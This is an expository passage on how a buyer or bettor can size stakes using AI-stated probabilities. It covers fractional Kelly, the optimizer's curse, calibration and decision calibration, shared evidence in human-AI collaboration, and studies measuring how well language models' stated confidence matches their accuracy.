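If the AI were calibrated at every level of confidence, the buyer could safely pick its highest ratings. She would lose that protection if she consulted several AIs and acted on the highest figure. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post on Smith and Winkler's idea, notes that they correct the estimates with hierarchical Bayesian analysis. In its simplest form, this method moves each estimate towards the average of similar cases, and moves it further when the estimates are noisier.

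### Staking a fraction of the Kelly stake

Gamblers usually take a simpler precaution and stake a fixed fraction *k* of the Kelly stake, a practice known as *fractional Kelly*. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, show that this amounts to changing one's mind about the probability. With *p* as the stated probability and *c* as the break-even probability, the Kelly stake is (*p* − *c*)/(1 − *c*). Now replace *p* with a belief partway between the two,

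*p*′ = *kp* + (1 − *k*)*c*.

Subtracting *c* from both sides gives *p*′ − *c* = *kp* − *kc* = *k*(*p* − *c*), so

(*p*′ − *c*)/(1 − *c*) = *k*(*p* − *c*)/(1 − *c*).

The left side is the full Kelly stake on the revised belief, and the right side is *k* times the Kelly stake on the original one. If the AI states 70% for a bet at even odds, staking half the Kelly amount is the same as staking the full Kelly amount on a belief of 60%.

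In a betting market, *c* is the price, so using fractional Kelly means partly deferring to the market. Beygelzimer and colleagues interpret *k* in Bayesian terms as the bettor's share of the combined evidence. If the bettor uses an AI's estimate based on the equivalent of 30 observations, and the price reflects the equivalent of 90, *k* is 30/(30 + 90), or a quarter. Deferring strongly is often wise. In an online contest called ProbabilitySports, the simple average of all forecasts beat 99.7% of the participants.

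A principal who doesn't know the right fraction can adjust it as results come in. Beygelzimer and colleagues propose raising *k* when the bettor proves right and lowering it when the market does. The buyer could do this by keeping half her money in cash, putting the other half in a separate fund that stakes the full Kelly amount on the AI's figures, and moving no money between the two. If the AI is good, the fund grows to a larger share of her wealth, and if it is hopeless, she loses at most the half she put into the fund.

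The same algebra shows a weakness of fractional Kelly outside markets. It always pulls the estimate towards break-even, but a break-even of 50% may reflect only the terms of sale, not how often lots succeed. Suppose lots average a 60% chance of success, and the AI's errors vary as much as the true chances do. If the AI rates a lot at 70%, the buyer should treat the chance as 65% and stake 30%, but half Kelly would stake only 20%. If the AI rates a lot at 50%, the buyer should treat the chance as 55% and stake 10%, but half Kelly would stake nothing. The buyer would do better to pull the estimates towards the average success rate and then stake the full Kelly amount.

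### Choosing the fraction

When the typical recommendation has no edge, break-even is the right point to pull towards, and a short calculation gives the best fraction. Let the true edges vary around zero with variance *s*², and let the AI's errors be independent of them, with variance *t*². For even-money bets on either side, the approximation gives average growth of

4*ks*² − 2*k*²(*s*² + *t*²),

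which is highest at

*k* = *s*²/(*s*² + *t*²).

If the true edges have a standard deviation of 10 points and the errors have a standard deviation of 5, the best stake is 80% of the Kelly amount. It falls to 20% if the errors' standard deviation is 20 points. When the two standard deviations are equal, full Kelly yields no growth on average, while half Kelly yields half the growth that perfect knowledge would. In *The Axiomatic Trader*, Li (2026) derives the same fraction for investment strategies and connects it to overfitting. Li calculates that traders who fit a model as complex as their data can support should stake at most half the Kelly amount on the model's raw estimates.

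Baker and McHale (2013), in *Optimal Betting Under Parameter Uncertainty*, consider a single bet with an estimated probability and also conclude that the stake should shrink. Their reduced stakes did better than the raw Kelly stakes in simulations and on tennis betting data. A rule of thumb in *Never Go Full Kelly* has the same form as the fraction above, with the square of the bet's own edge in place of *s*². For a 70% chance at even money, it gives half Kelly if the estimate's standard deviation is 20 percentage points and 94% of Kelly if it is 5. Morse, in *Fractional Kelly*, recalculated Baker and McHale's example and got about half Kelly in the first case and nearly full Kelly in the second.

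Morse also notes that their proof that full Kelly is never optimal assumes the bettor can take either side. Smaller stakes can still help a bettor who can take only one. For the buyer whose errors were as large as her edge, staking 56% of the stated Kelly amount would raise the share of growth she keeps from 24% to about 61%. But she would need to know the size of her true edge to choose that figure. Aldous and Bruss asked whether a gambler who knew only the typical size of the errors could do better by adjusting the stakes, and in preliminary work they found it difficult to improve on unadjusted stakes.

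Thorp argues for half Kelly without any such estimate. According to *Why fractional Kelly?*, he blames overbetting less on uncertainty itself than on a general tendency to overestimate the chance of winning. Half Kelly protects against such overestimates at little cost. Suppose the true chance is 55%. If the AI is accurate, a buyer who halves her stakes typically ends 100 lots with 1.46 times her starting money, compared with 1.65 times at full stakes. If the AI states 60%, halving her stakes gives her the full 1.65 times. If it states 70%, she ends with 0.99 times her starting money, compared with 0.01 times at full stakes.

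Staking only a fraction of the Kelly amount is less useful when somebody has already corrected the estimate. Li warns that pulling an estimate towards the average and staking a fraction of Kelly are the same correction, so doing both shrinks the stake twice. *Optimal Betting* (2025) describes a similar equivalence for investment portfolios. Suppose the AI's raw estimate is 60%, the right correction brings it down to 55%, and the AI reports the corrected figure. The buyer should stake 10%. If she halves that to 5%, she gives up a quarter of her growth, which is worthwhile only if she wants the lower risk. She can make the same mistake without a formula by habitually discounting the AI's stated estimates.

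*Kelly betting on horse races with uncertainty in probability estimates* (Metel, 2017) simulated bets on 6,000 races at Tokyo Racecourse, divided into five sets. From a starting sum of 500, full Kelly ended with 1,038 on average and half Kelly, which halves every stake, with 743. The model's inputs included the betting odds, so its estimates already partly reflected the market's, which may be why halving the stakes reduced winnings so much. A third method adjusted for the uncertainty in each race separately. Its strictest version bet on about half as many races, with larger stakes on those it kept, and ended with 1,244. With only five sets of races, luck could explain much of the difference, but the result suggests that cutting the doubtful bets can work better than cutting all bets equally.

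### Can Kelly stakes be too cautious?

Hsieh, Barmish and Gubner (2017) argue in *Kelly Betting Can Be Too Conservative* that the Kelly formula sometimes gives a stake that is far too small. In one example, a bet almost always wins an amount equal to the stake but very occasionally loses 100 times the stake. However rare the loss, the Kelly stake can never exceed 1% of wealth, because a larger stake could lose more than the bettor has. If returns follow a normal distribution, which allows losses of any size, the formula gives a stake of zero, even when the average return is four times the standard deviation. When Hsieh and colleagues used a million returns simulated from such a distribution instead of the distribution itself, the best stake was about 90% of wealth.

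The objection is sound when the extreme loss exists only in the model. No real asset can fall without limit, and a formula that forbids every bet because of an impossible loss is useless. The objection is much weaker when the loss can happen. If the chance of the 100-fold loss is one in a thousand on each bet, a bettor who looks at 50 past results has about a 95% chance of seeing no such loss, and would then stake everything. The chance of surviving 1,000 such bets is about 37%.

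A rare loss matters even when it can't exceed the stake. *Why fractional Kelly?* gives the example of a stock priced at 100 that has a 60% chance of rising to 125 and a 40% chance of falling to 75, for which the Kelly stake is 80% of wealth. Adding a 1% chance that the stock becomes worthless cuts the best stake to a little under half of wealth. If an adviser leaves out that 1%, the probabilities are off by only about a percentage point, but an investor who trusts them stakes over one and a half times the best amount.

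## What must the AI report for the user to work out the edge?

Even perfectly accurate confidence doesn't tell the buyer how much to stake, because the stake depends on the edge. Suppose the AI gives one lot a 90% chance of success, but the lot would lose 11.5 times as much if it failed as it would earn if it succeeded. Its break-even probability is 92%, so she should stake nothing on it. Suppose the AI gives another lot a 40% chance, and that lot would earn three times what it could lose. Its break-even probability is 25%, so the Kelly stake is 20% of her wealth, even though the AI is less confident in this lot than in the first.

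### Payoffs and the next-best option

The break-even probability also depends on what the principal would do otherwise. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, derive it from four payoffs, those of acting and of not acting in a good case and in a bad one. Let *B* be how much better off she is by acting in a good case, and *A* how much better off she is by not acting in a bad one. Break-even is then

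*c* = *A*/(*A* + *B*).

Suppose the buyer can put $1,000 into a lot on even terms or keep it in cash. *A* and *B* are both $1,000, and break-even is 50%. If she could put the money into a deal certain to earn $200 instead of keeping it in cash, *A* would rise to $1,200, *B* would fall to $800, and break-even would rise to 60%. The 55% lots would no longer have an edge, even though the lots themselves hadn't changed. The Kelly stake on an 80% lot would fall from 60% to 50%, with the rest going into the certain deal.

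In medicine, the payoffs are mostly the harms from mistakes. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) uses a model in which a radiologist should act when the odds of disease exceed the harm from a false alarm divided by the harm from a missed case. If a missed case is nine times as harmful, the radiologist should act when the chance of disease is above 10%. The radiologist then has good reason to act even when an AI is 85% confident that a patient is healthy, because that leaves a 15% chance of disease.

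One AI may advise thousands of users with different payoffs, and it usually knows few of those payoffs. If it built a guess about the payoffs into a single grade, the grade would mislead any user whose payoffs differed from the guess. A probability can be useful to all of them, provided it is accurate in the right sense.

### What calibration guarantees

A calibrated forecast is enough, up to a point. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues, 2025) restates the well-known result that when a forecast is fully calibrated, no rule that uses only the forecast does better on average than acting as if it were true. The reason is the same as for the mixed lots in the previous section, where a buyer who can't tell apart lots with the same rating does best to treat each as having the group's average chance. The result holds for any payoffs and any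 taste for risk, so it covers Samuelson's cautious Harriet as well as the Kelly investor.

The result also holds in reverse. According to *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026), forecasts are calibrated if and only if nobody who relies on them alone has *swap regret*. Swap regret is the amount a person could have gained by replacing every use of one action with another. For instance, if lots rated at 70% have a true chance of only 60%, the buyer would gain by replacing every 40% stake with a 20% stake. Of the measures from economics and computer science, Hu and Wu's Calibration Decision Loss is the closest to her concern. It is the largest swap regret that the forecasts could cause in any decision with payoffs in a fixed range. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) notes that this measure is hard to use in practice because it takes a lot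 of data to estimate and can jump when the forecasts barely change.

A good Brier score offers less protection. Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023), in *U-Calibration*, prove that forecasts tuned to one such score can still serve some users badly. The inflated adviser from the first section has a better Brier score than the base-rate adviser. But a buyer who breaks even at 85% would take the five lots it rates at 90%, of which four succeed. One failure costs her 5.7 times what a success earns, so she loses money overall. She would have bought nothing if she had relied on the base-rate adviser's 60%.

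Kleinberg and colleagues therefore measure U-calibration error, the most that any principal with bounded payoffs could lose by following the forecasts instead of always using the base rate. Calibrated forecasts keep this error low, and so do some miscalibrated ones. Their forecasting algorithm keeps the expected error within a limit that grows with the square root of the number of forecasts, so a hundred times as many forecasts raise the limit only tenfold. *Toward Simultaneously Optimal Regret in U-Calibration* (2026) points out that some principals could beat this rate by learning directly from the outcomes, and asks whether a single forecaster could match the best rate for every principal.

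Always using the base rate is a weak benchmark, however, because a forecaster can meet it without any resolution. The guarantee also requires bounded payoffs, and a Kelly bettor's payoff, the logarithm of her wealth, has no lower limit. She would have to cap her stakes to be sure of the guarantee.

### Decisions with many possible outcomes

Calibration is much harder to achieve when there are many possible outcomes. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an AI that assigns probabilities to seven skin conditions. Full calibration would require that, among all patients given the same seven probabilities, each condition occurs as often as its probability indicates. The amount of data needed to establish this grows exponentially with the number of conditions.

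Developers often check only whether the AI's confidence in its top diagnosis is accurate. Zhao and colleagues prove that this check supports just one kind of decision, whether to accept the top answer or abstain at a fixed loss. Suppose the AI gives an 80% chance that a mark is a harmless mole, and such diagnoses are right 80% of the time. The doctor still can't tell whether the AI's figure for melanoma is accurate, and whether she should treat may depend on that figure.

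Zhao and colleagues propose *decision calibration*, which lies between the two. It requires that, for each decision-maker in a chosen set, the average loss calculated from the forecasts equals the actual average loss. Nobody in the set could then do better by following the rule that suits someone else's payoffs, and everyone in it can work out in advance how much loss to expect. If the set consists of everyone who chooses among at most *K* actions, the amount of data needed grows only polynomially with *K* and the number of outcomes. Their method finds the decision rule whose results differ most from the forecasts, groups the cases by the action this rule would choose, and corrects the forecasts in each group by their average error. It repeats these steps until no rule reveals a large discrepancy.

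One test of the method used a classifier of skin images that was about 90% accurate. A hospital that used the classifier's probabilities to decide whom to treat would have suffered much larger losses than those probabilities implied. After recalibration, expected and actual losses nearly matched. Across 500 randomly generated sets of payoffs, with three actions each, the gap between expected and actual losses also shrank, but the decisions improved only slightly. The main benefit was a more accurate estimate of losses, which applies to patients on average and not to any one patient.

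Decision calibration for *K* actions doesn't cover a buyer who can stake any share of her wealth, because she has an unlimited number of actions. For yes-or-no outcomes, *Improved Multi-Dimensional Forecasting for Swap Regret* (2026) credits Hu and Wu with a guarantee that holds however many actions she has. The paper also shows that a strong guarantee of this kind for many outcomes would bring a breakthrough on a hard problem in calibration, so it may be a long way off. Until then, the buyer could limit herself to a few stakes, such as 0%, 5%, 10% and 20%.

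Kiyani and colleagues look for the rule a cautious principal should follow when she knows that calibration is only partial. They choose the one with the best result in the worst case her known guarantee allows. With no guarantee, she takes the safest action, and with a weak one, she acts on an adjusted probability. Decision calibration is already enough for her to act on the stated probabilities without adjusting them.

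### Shared and independent evidence

So far, the buyer has used only the AI's number, but she usually knows something herself. Suppose half of all lots sell at a profit. The AI studies the sales records and gives a lot a 70% chance of doing so. She inspects the goods and also arrives at 70%. Suppose also that the two kinds of evidence are independent, meaning that the records don't help predict what an inspection will find among profitable lots or among unprofitable ones. She can then multiply the odds. Each estimate gives odds of 7 to 3, so the combined odds are 49 to 9, or about 84%. If she and the AI read the same records in the same way, her estimate adds nothing and the figure stays at 70%.

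At even odds, the Kelly stake is 69% if the evidence is independent and 40% if it is shared, so counting shared evidence twice leads a buyer to overbet. If the true chance is 70% and she stakes 69%, her growth is 1.6% a round instead of the 8.2% she would get by staking 40%. She loses less growth by making the opposite mistake: if the evidence is independent and she stakes only 40%, she keeps 78% of the possible growth.

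She also needs the base rate, because to combine two independent opinions she multiplies their odds and divides by the base-rate odds. If 60% of all lots succeed, two independent opinions of 70% combine to 78%. If 70% of all lots succeed, neither opinion adds information and the combined figure is still 70%.

When the outcome is rare, shared and independent evidence can lead to very different probabilities. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. One flag raises the chance of disease to 6.5%, and two independent flags raise it to 83.1%. If both flags come from the same feature of the same X-ray, the chance is still 6.5%.

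Amin and colleagues measure overlap as the share of the AI's clues that the person already has, and study someone who treats all of the AI's clues as new. When overlap is low, she decides better with the AI than without it. When overlap is intermediate, only a strong AI improves her decisions, and a weak one makes them worse. When overlap is high, either she or the AI should decide alone. In their model, a more capable AI has about the same overlap as a weaker one if both draw on the same pool of information.

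Radiologists seem to make this mistake. Agarwal and colleagues had 227 of them read chest X-rays with and without an AI's probabilities. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its probabilities didn't improve their accuracy on average. Seeing the patients' clinical histories, which the AI didn't use, did improve it. In the model that best fitted their answers, radiologists gave the AI too little weight and treated its reading as independent of their own, although both came from the same image. Agarwal and colleagues show that the AI's help would still have been beneficial if radiologists had only underweighted it, but neglecting the shared evidence can make it harmful.

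That explanation may not apply everywhere. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) found that a similar model fitted its data less well than two alternatives. Its 377 participants judged whether people in photographs were over 21, and the AI told them which answer was more likely but gave no probability. Kovach and colleagues point out that when people don't know how reliable such advice is, there is no single correct amount to change their minds. The same is true for a user whose AI reports only a verdict.

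No fixed formula can solve the problem of shared evidence. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) consider rules that turn two calibrated probabilities into a yes-or-no answer, such as averaging them or following the more confident party. Unless a rule in effect always defers to the same party, it will in some situations do worse than the less accurate of the two. For example, when an AI reports 95% confidence, it may be right 95% of the time overall but much less often when an expert disagrees. Complete certainty is the exception, because a calibrated party is never wrong when it is certain. Otherwise the principal needs independent evidence, or a record of how often each party was right when they agreed and when they disagreed.

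The user's own probability estimate also has to be sound. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026) reanalysed the data on the 227 radiologists and found that, among those of similar accuracy, the ones whose confidence more closely matched their accuracy gained more from the AI.

### When more confidence should mean less reliance

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez argue that calibrated confidence can prevent a rational person from making the best decisions. By rational they mean that more confidence, whether hers or the AI's, never makes her less willing to act. The table adds numbers to a small example from their proof. The buyer considers 600 lots in six groups of 100, on even terms, and each cell gives the share of lots that succeed.

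| Buyer's own view | AI states 53% | AI states 60% | AI states 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful | 40% | no lots | no lots |
| Unsure | 40% | 80% | no lots |
| Keen | 80% | 40% | 80% |

The AI is calibrated in every column. The buyer's judgement is sound too, since lots succeed 40% of the time when she is doubtful, 60% when she is unsure and 67% when she is keen. But when the AI states 60%, she should buy if she is unsure and decline if she is keen. This could happen if the lots she is keen on at 60% are mostly famous brands, which counterfeiters like to copy.

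If she puts $1,000 into each lot she buys, the best rule earns $180,000. A rational buyer can earn at most $160,000, because she can't take the good lots she is unsure about without also taking the bad ones she is keen on. The mistake is larger if she also chooses how much to stake on each lot. The AI's 60% implies a Kelly stake of 20% whether she is unsure or keen, but the right stake is 60% when she is unsure and nothing when she is keen.

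Their remedy is *alignment* between the two kinds of confidence. It requires that if both the AI and the person are more confident about one group of cases than another, the first group succeeds at least as often. Under perfect alignment, some rational rule is always optimal. The AI can achieve alignment by calibrating its figures separately at each level of the person's confidence. In the table, it would report 80% when the buyer is unsure and 40% when she is keen, instead of 60% for both. It needs her view as an input before it can do this.

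Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez first looked for the effect in existing data on 471 people who did four tasks with AI advice. The advice improved people's judgements in all four, but people with advice beat the AI alone only at recognising cities, the task with the best alignment. This is weak evidence, because the four tasks can differ in many ways besides alignment.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez then ran an experiment, described in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025). They recruited 703 people, 302 of them only to supply data for recalibrating the AI. The others formed four groups of about 100 and played 24 rounds of a card game. In each round, a player saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 red and black cards, guessed the colour of a card drawn at random from the pile, and stated how confident they were. The player then saw the AI's probability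 that the card was red and could change the guess. The AI was calibrated by design. For each probability it gave, half the piles contained more red cards than that probability implied, and half contained fewer by the same amount.

The researchers varied alignment by choosing which cards the players saw. In the least aligned group, the visible cards leaned towards the AI's figure, so when a pile had more red cards than the AI stated, players tended to see too few red cards. In another group the visible cards leaned away from the AI's figure, and in a third they were a fair sample. The largest violation of alignment was 20 percentage points in the first group, against 10 and 6 in the other two.

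When players' first guess was not the pile's majority colour, those in the two better-aligned groups switched to that colour at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the least aligned group. A fourth group saw cards with the same bias as the least aligned group, but its AI's figures were recalibrated to the players' confidence. The largest violation of alignment fell to 12 points, but the share of best final guesses rose by only about 2 points. The evidence for that gain was strong when the first guess was already the best one and weak otherwise.

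The 2-point difference in the comparison with the fourth group is a better guide to what a designer could gain from improving the AI's report than the 15-point difference among the first three groups. Only the comparison with the fourth group changes the report and nothing else. The first three groups differed in the cards they saw, not in the AI's numbers. In the least aligned group, the AI disagreed with players less often, so it had fewer chances to correct a bad first guess. The theoretical limit on rational players doesn't explain the 15-point difference, because the best rational use of the two confidences would have been almost as accurate in that group as in the others. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez expect a gain larger than 2 points from finer recalibration or more data.

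Alignment could also help people learn when to follow an AI, according to *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026). If a person has four levels of confidence and the AI can give twelve different figures, as in the card game, she may have to learn the right choice for each of 48 combinations. Under perfect alignment, she needs only four cut-offs in the AI's confidence, one for each level of her own. The analysis assumes that she learns the outcome even when she doesn't act, but a buyer who declines a given lot may never find out whether it would have sold at a profit.

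### What a sufficient report contains

Suppose each dollar put into a lot earns 67 cents if the lot sells at a profit and is lost otherwise. The user then breaks even when the chance of a profit is 60%. In a sufficient report, the AI might give the lot a 70% chance of selling at a profit and add that 60% of similar lots do. It would also say that it based the estimate on sales records, not an inspection, and that about 70% of the similar lots it had given a 70% chance sold at a profit.

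If the buyer has no information of her own, her Kelly stake is 25%. If her own inspection independently points to 70%, the combined probability is 78% and her stake rises to 46%. If her 70% comes from the same sales records the AI used, her stake stays at 25%. She could not tell these cases apart if the AI reported only its 70%.

She has to supply her selling costs and what else she could do with the money, since both affect break-even. If she wants the AI to allow for her own judgement, she should record her estimate before she sees the AI's. If the AI has a record of past pairs of estimates, it can report how often lots succeeded when the two estimates were similar to the current ones. That rate already reflects any overlap in their evidence, so she doesn't have to work it out. When the AI recommends several lots at once, she also needs to know which estimates depend on the same assumption,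 such as a forecast of demand, because those lots may fail together.

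## Is the confidence that AI systems state good enough to size stakes by?

Language models' stated confidence often ranks their answers usefully, but the exact figures are much less reliable. If the buyer has time to inspect only three of ten lots, she can start with the three that the AI rates highest, because she only needs the ratings to be in the right order. If she has to decide how much money to put into each lot, she needs the figures to be right too.

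### Order and size

Suppose the AI rates three lots at 60%, 70% and 90%, and their true chances of success are 55%, 60% and 70%. Moving every rating halfway to 50% would correct all three. A buyer who can take only one lot would still choose the same one, but at even odds the correction would halve her Kelly stakes, from 20%, 40% and 80% of her money to 10%, 20% and 40%. Any correction that preserves the ranking still changes the stake on every lot whose rating it moves.

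A fixed cut-off also depends on the size of the ratings. If the buyer takes every lot rated above 65%, she takes two lots before the correction and one after it. The correction can also change the ranking by edge when the lots have different break-even points. Suppose break-even is 70% for the lot rated at 90% and 55% for the lot rated at 70%. The first lot has the larger stated edge, 20 points against 15. After the correction, the edges are 0 and 5 points, so the second lot is better.

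In *Ordinal Gates, Cardinal Bets*, Singh and Rezaeimanesh (2026) tested both uses of confidence on stock news. Language models read headlines about companies in the Nasdaq-100 index, predicted whether each share would rise or fall, and gave their confidence. The researchers fitted all corrections on data from 2021 and tested them on data from 2022 and 2023.

For ranking, they calculated confidence from two models' internal scores for the words "up" and "down". It was nearly always about 97%, and its ECE was about 0.47. A correction with a single parameter cut the ECE to between 0.03 and 0.04, but the most confident predictions were exactly the same ones as before. Selecting them brought little benefit anyway, because accuracy hardly varied with confidence. If a principal keeps only the most confident share φ of the predictions, accuracy can rise by at most

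√(resolution × (1 − φ)/φ).

The best resolution in the test was about 0.001, so keeping the top tenth could add no more than √(0.001 × 9), or about 9 percentage points. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) found the same limit in AI-written programs. Recalibration greatly improved the Brier score, but the corrected figures predicted success hardly better than the average pass rate.

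Singh and Rezaeimanesh sized positions by the confidence of nine open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each position was 2*p* − 1, the Kelly stake for an even-money bet at confidence *p*, multiplied by a scale. They chose the scale on the 2021 data so that the portfolio's volatility, the standard deviation of its returns, would be 5% a year. They fitted one scale to the raw confidence and another to confidence corrected by past success rates, then swapped them. With the scale fitted to corrected confidence, average volatility was 11.8% for raw confidence and 8.4% for corrected confidence. With the scale fitted to raw confidence, it was 9.8% for raw confidence and 3.3% for corrected confidence. An investor who recalibrates or replaces the AI therefore has to refit the rule that turns confidence into stakes. Even with its own scale, the raw confidence of one model, Qwen2.5-7B,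 led to as much as 2.8 times the intended risk.

Stakes sized by corrected confidence earned 9.2 percentage points a year more, after a deduction for risk, than stakes sized by raw confidence when each had its own scale. Part of this gain did not come from better information, because returns also improved when the researchers fitted the correction to shuffled outcomes. Using the real outcomes added only 3.6 points more. The advantage also fell to 1.6 points, too little to distinguish from zero, when the researchers adjusted both scales about once a month to keep volatility near the target. A principal who watches the results and adjusts all stakes together can therefore undo much of the harm from badly sized confidence. The models predicted the direction of the next session correctly only 50.3% to 51.8% of the time, so the results are more useful as evidence about scaling than as a guide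 to trading on news.

### How closely stated confidence matches accuracy

In December 2025, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested five leading models on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi, all of which resolved after the models' training data ended. Expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, ranged from 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.395 for GPT-5.2.

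The highest figure is probably a scoring artefact. Nel asked for the probability that the answer was "yes", and GPT-5.2 gave a figure above 50% for 299 of the 300 questions. Only 40% of the questions resolved "yes", so if those figures had been probabilities of "yes", GPT-5.2 would have been right about 40% of the time. It was right 65% of the time, so most likely it gave its confidence in whichever answer it had picked. On that reading, its stated confidence was 80% and its accuracy was 65%, which makes it overconfident by about 15 points instead of 40. Claude Opus 4.5's stated confidence was 74% and its accuracy was 69%.

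In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, all four agents were instead underconfident. The results they considered most likely happened more often than they said they would. Their expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.068 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 0.116 for Claude Opus 4.8. The agents were underconfident partly because favourites did unusually well in this tournament. Teams that the betting market gave about a 62% chance of winning won 78% of the time.

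In *LLM-SoccerArena*, Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues (2026) collected 8,736 forecasts of the same 104 matches from seven models and found no consistent bias in the average probabilities. They also asked each model to rate its overall confidence in each forecast from 0 to 1. The share of correct top picks rose from 49.8% in the lowest confidence group to 73.1% in the highest, but they warn that the confidence score isn't a probability of being right. Someone could therefore use the probabilities to size stakes roughly, but could use the confidence score only to rank forecasts.

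Several studies have since tested newer models on other tasks. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) had models tell AI-generated portraits from real ones. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) asked models to read values from images of charts and tables. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) had models judge whether texts contained hallucinations (false or unsupported statements). In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked a model to predict which open mathematical problems it would solve.

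| Task | Model | Average stated confidence minus accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting AI-generated portraits | Claude Fable 5 | −5.7 |
| Spotting AI-generated portraits | GPT-5.6 Sol | +0.1 |
| Reading charts | Claude Fable 5 | −7.8 |
| Reading charts | GPT-5.6 Sol | +0.8 |
| Reading charts | Gemini 3.1 Pro | +13.5 |
| Detecting hallucinations | GPT-6 Sol | +16 |
| Detecting hallucinations | GPT-6 Luna | +18 |
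| Solving open problems | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | +51.4 |

On the charts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both stated an average confidence of 98%, but GPT-5.6 Sol was 97% accurate and Gemini 3.1 Pro was 84% accurate. A buyer who switched from one to the other would have to interpret the same number differently. The task may matter more than the model. GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence almost exactly matched its accuracy on portraits and charts, while its Ultra version's confidence was 51 points too high on open problems. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* found that, among a group of models built to return probabilities, the dataset accounted for 58% of the variation in overconfidence and the model for 15%. Good calibration on one kind of question is therefore weak evidence of good calibration on another.

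An average gap near zero can also hide overstatements and understatements that cancel out, which the ECE would pick up. The lowest recent ECE values come from *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026), where models sorted texts into categories. The median was 0.066 for Claude Opus 5, 0.073 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.075 for Claude Sonnet 5. The other 16 language models all had values above 0.157. None of these studies tested the newest models, such as Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4.

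Overstated confidence does less harm when the advice is strong. If an AI overstated every chance by seven points, about the error in the text-sorting study, the buyer would keep about 90% of the possible growth on an 80% lot but lose money over time on a 55% lot. If it overstated them by 16 points, GPT-6 Sol's gap in detecting hallucinations, her money would not grow even on a 70% lot. The best recent figures are therefore good enough to size stakes on strong recommendations, provided they hold for her task, but not on weak ones.

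### Good order, wrong size

In August 2026, Khaitan and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. The model stated a probability for each one and then spent nearly three weeks trying to prove or disprove them. The researchers removed 13 entries that were already solved or had defective wording. On the remaining 87, the average stated probability was 61.7%, and the model solved nine, or 10.3%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have received for stating 50% every time.

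The order was still informative. A conjecture the model solved had a 71% chance of being rated higher than one it didn't solve. The model solved four of the 17 conjectures rated 75% or higher and five of the other 70. A mathematician with time for only 17 would therefore have done well to choose the highest-rated ones.

But if a solution is worth three times the effort that a failed attempt wastes, break-even is 25%, and the stated figures would have justified attempting all 87 problems. The actual success rate exceeded 25% in only one band, the eight problems rated between 80% and 89%, of which the model solved three. With only nine successes in total, even the ranking is uncertain. The optimizer's curse may also explain part of the gap between stated and actual success rates, since the model picked these problems because it rated its chances highly.

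Medical questions also show that how well a model's confidence ranks its answers is different from how accurate its stated probabilities are. *Jev in Medicine* (2026) compared GPT-6 Sol with Jev, a model built to return probabilities. GPT-6 Sol made 237 errors and had given 180 of those answers a probability of at least 90%. Jev made 346 errors but had given only 48 of them a probability that high. Jev therefore looks safer for someone who stakes heavily on any answer rated at least 90%. But when the researchers kept only the more confident half of each model's answers, both models were right about 94% of the time, and over all possible cut-offs GPT-6 Sol did better. A clinic that used confidence only to decide which answers a doctor should check would do at least as well with GPT-6 Sol.

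*What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing* (2026) found a similar pattern in more than 23,000 candidate answers to mathematics problems. Average confidence was 79% and accuracy 52%, but a right answer had a 72% chance of getting higher confidence than a wrong one.

Stated confidence isn't always higher for right answers than for wrong ones, either. In another of Sánchez's tests, AI agents searched a folder of financial documents for answers and stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong. *Last Step Matters* (2026) asked agents for their confidence during long tasks. Halfway through, their average confidence was 77%, but only 31% of the attempts eventually succeeded. Confidence at that stage was also a weak guide to which attempts would fail. By the end, average confidence had fallen to 65%, which was still much too high. The agent's own estimate would therefore give a principal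 little help in deciding halfway whether to keep paying for the work.

### What happens when models bet

AI forecasts have improved quickly. According to *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the best systems now roughly match superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, although the human forecasts date from 2024. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots by only 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. But a bettor also has to beat the market price and choose sensible stakes.

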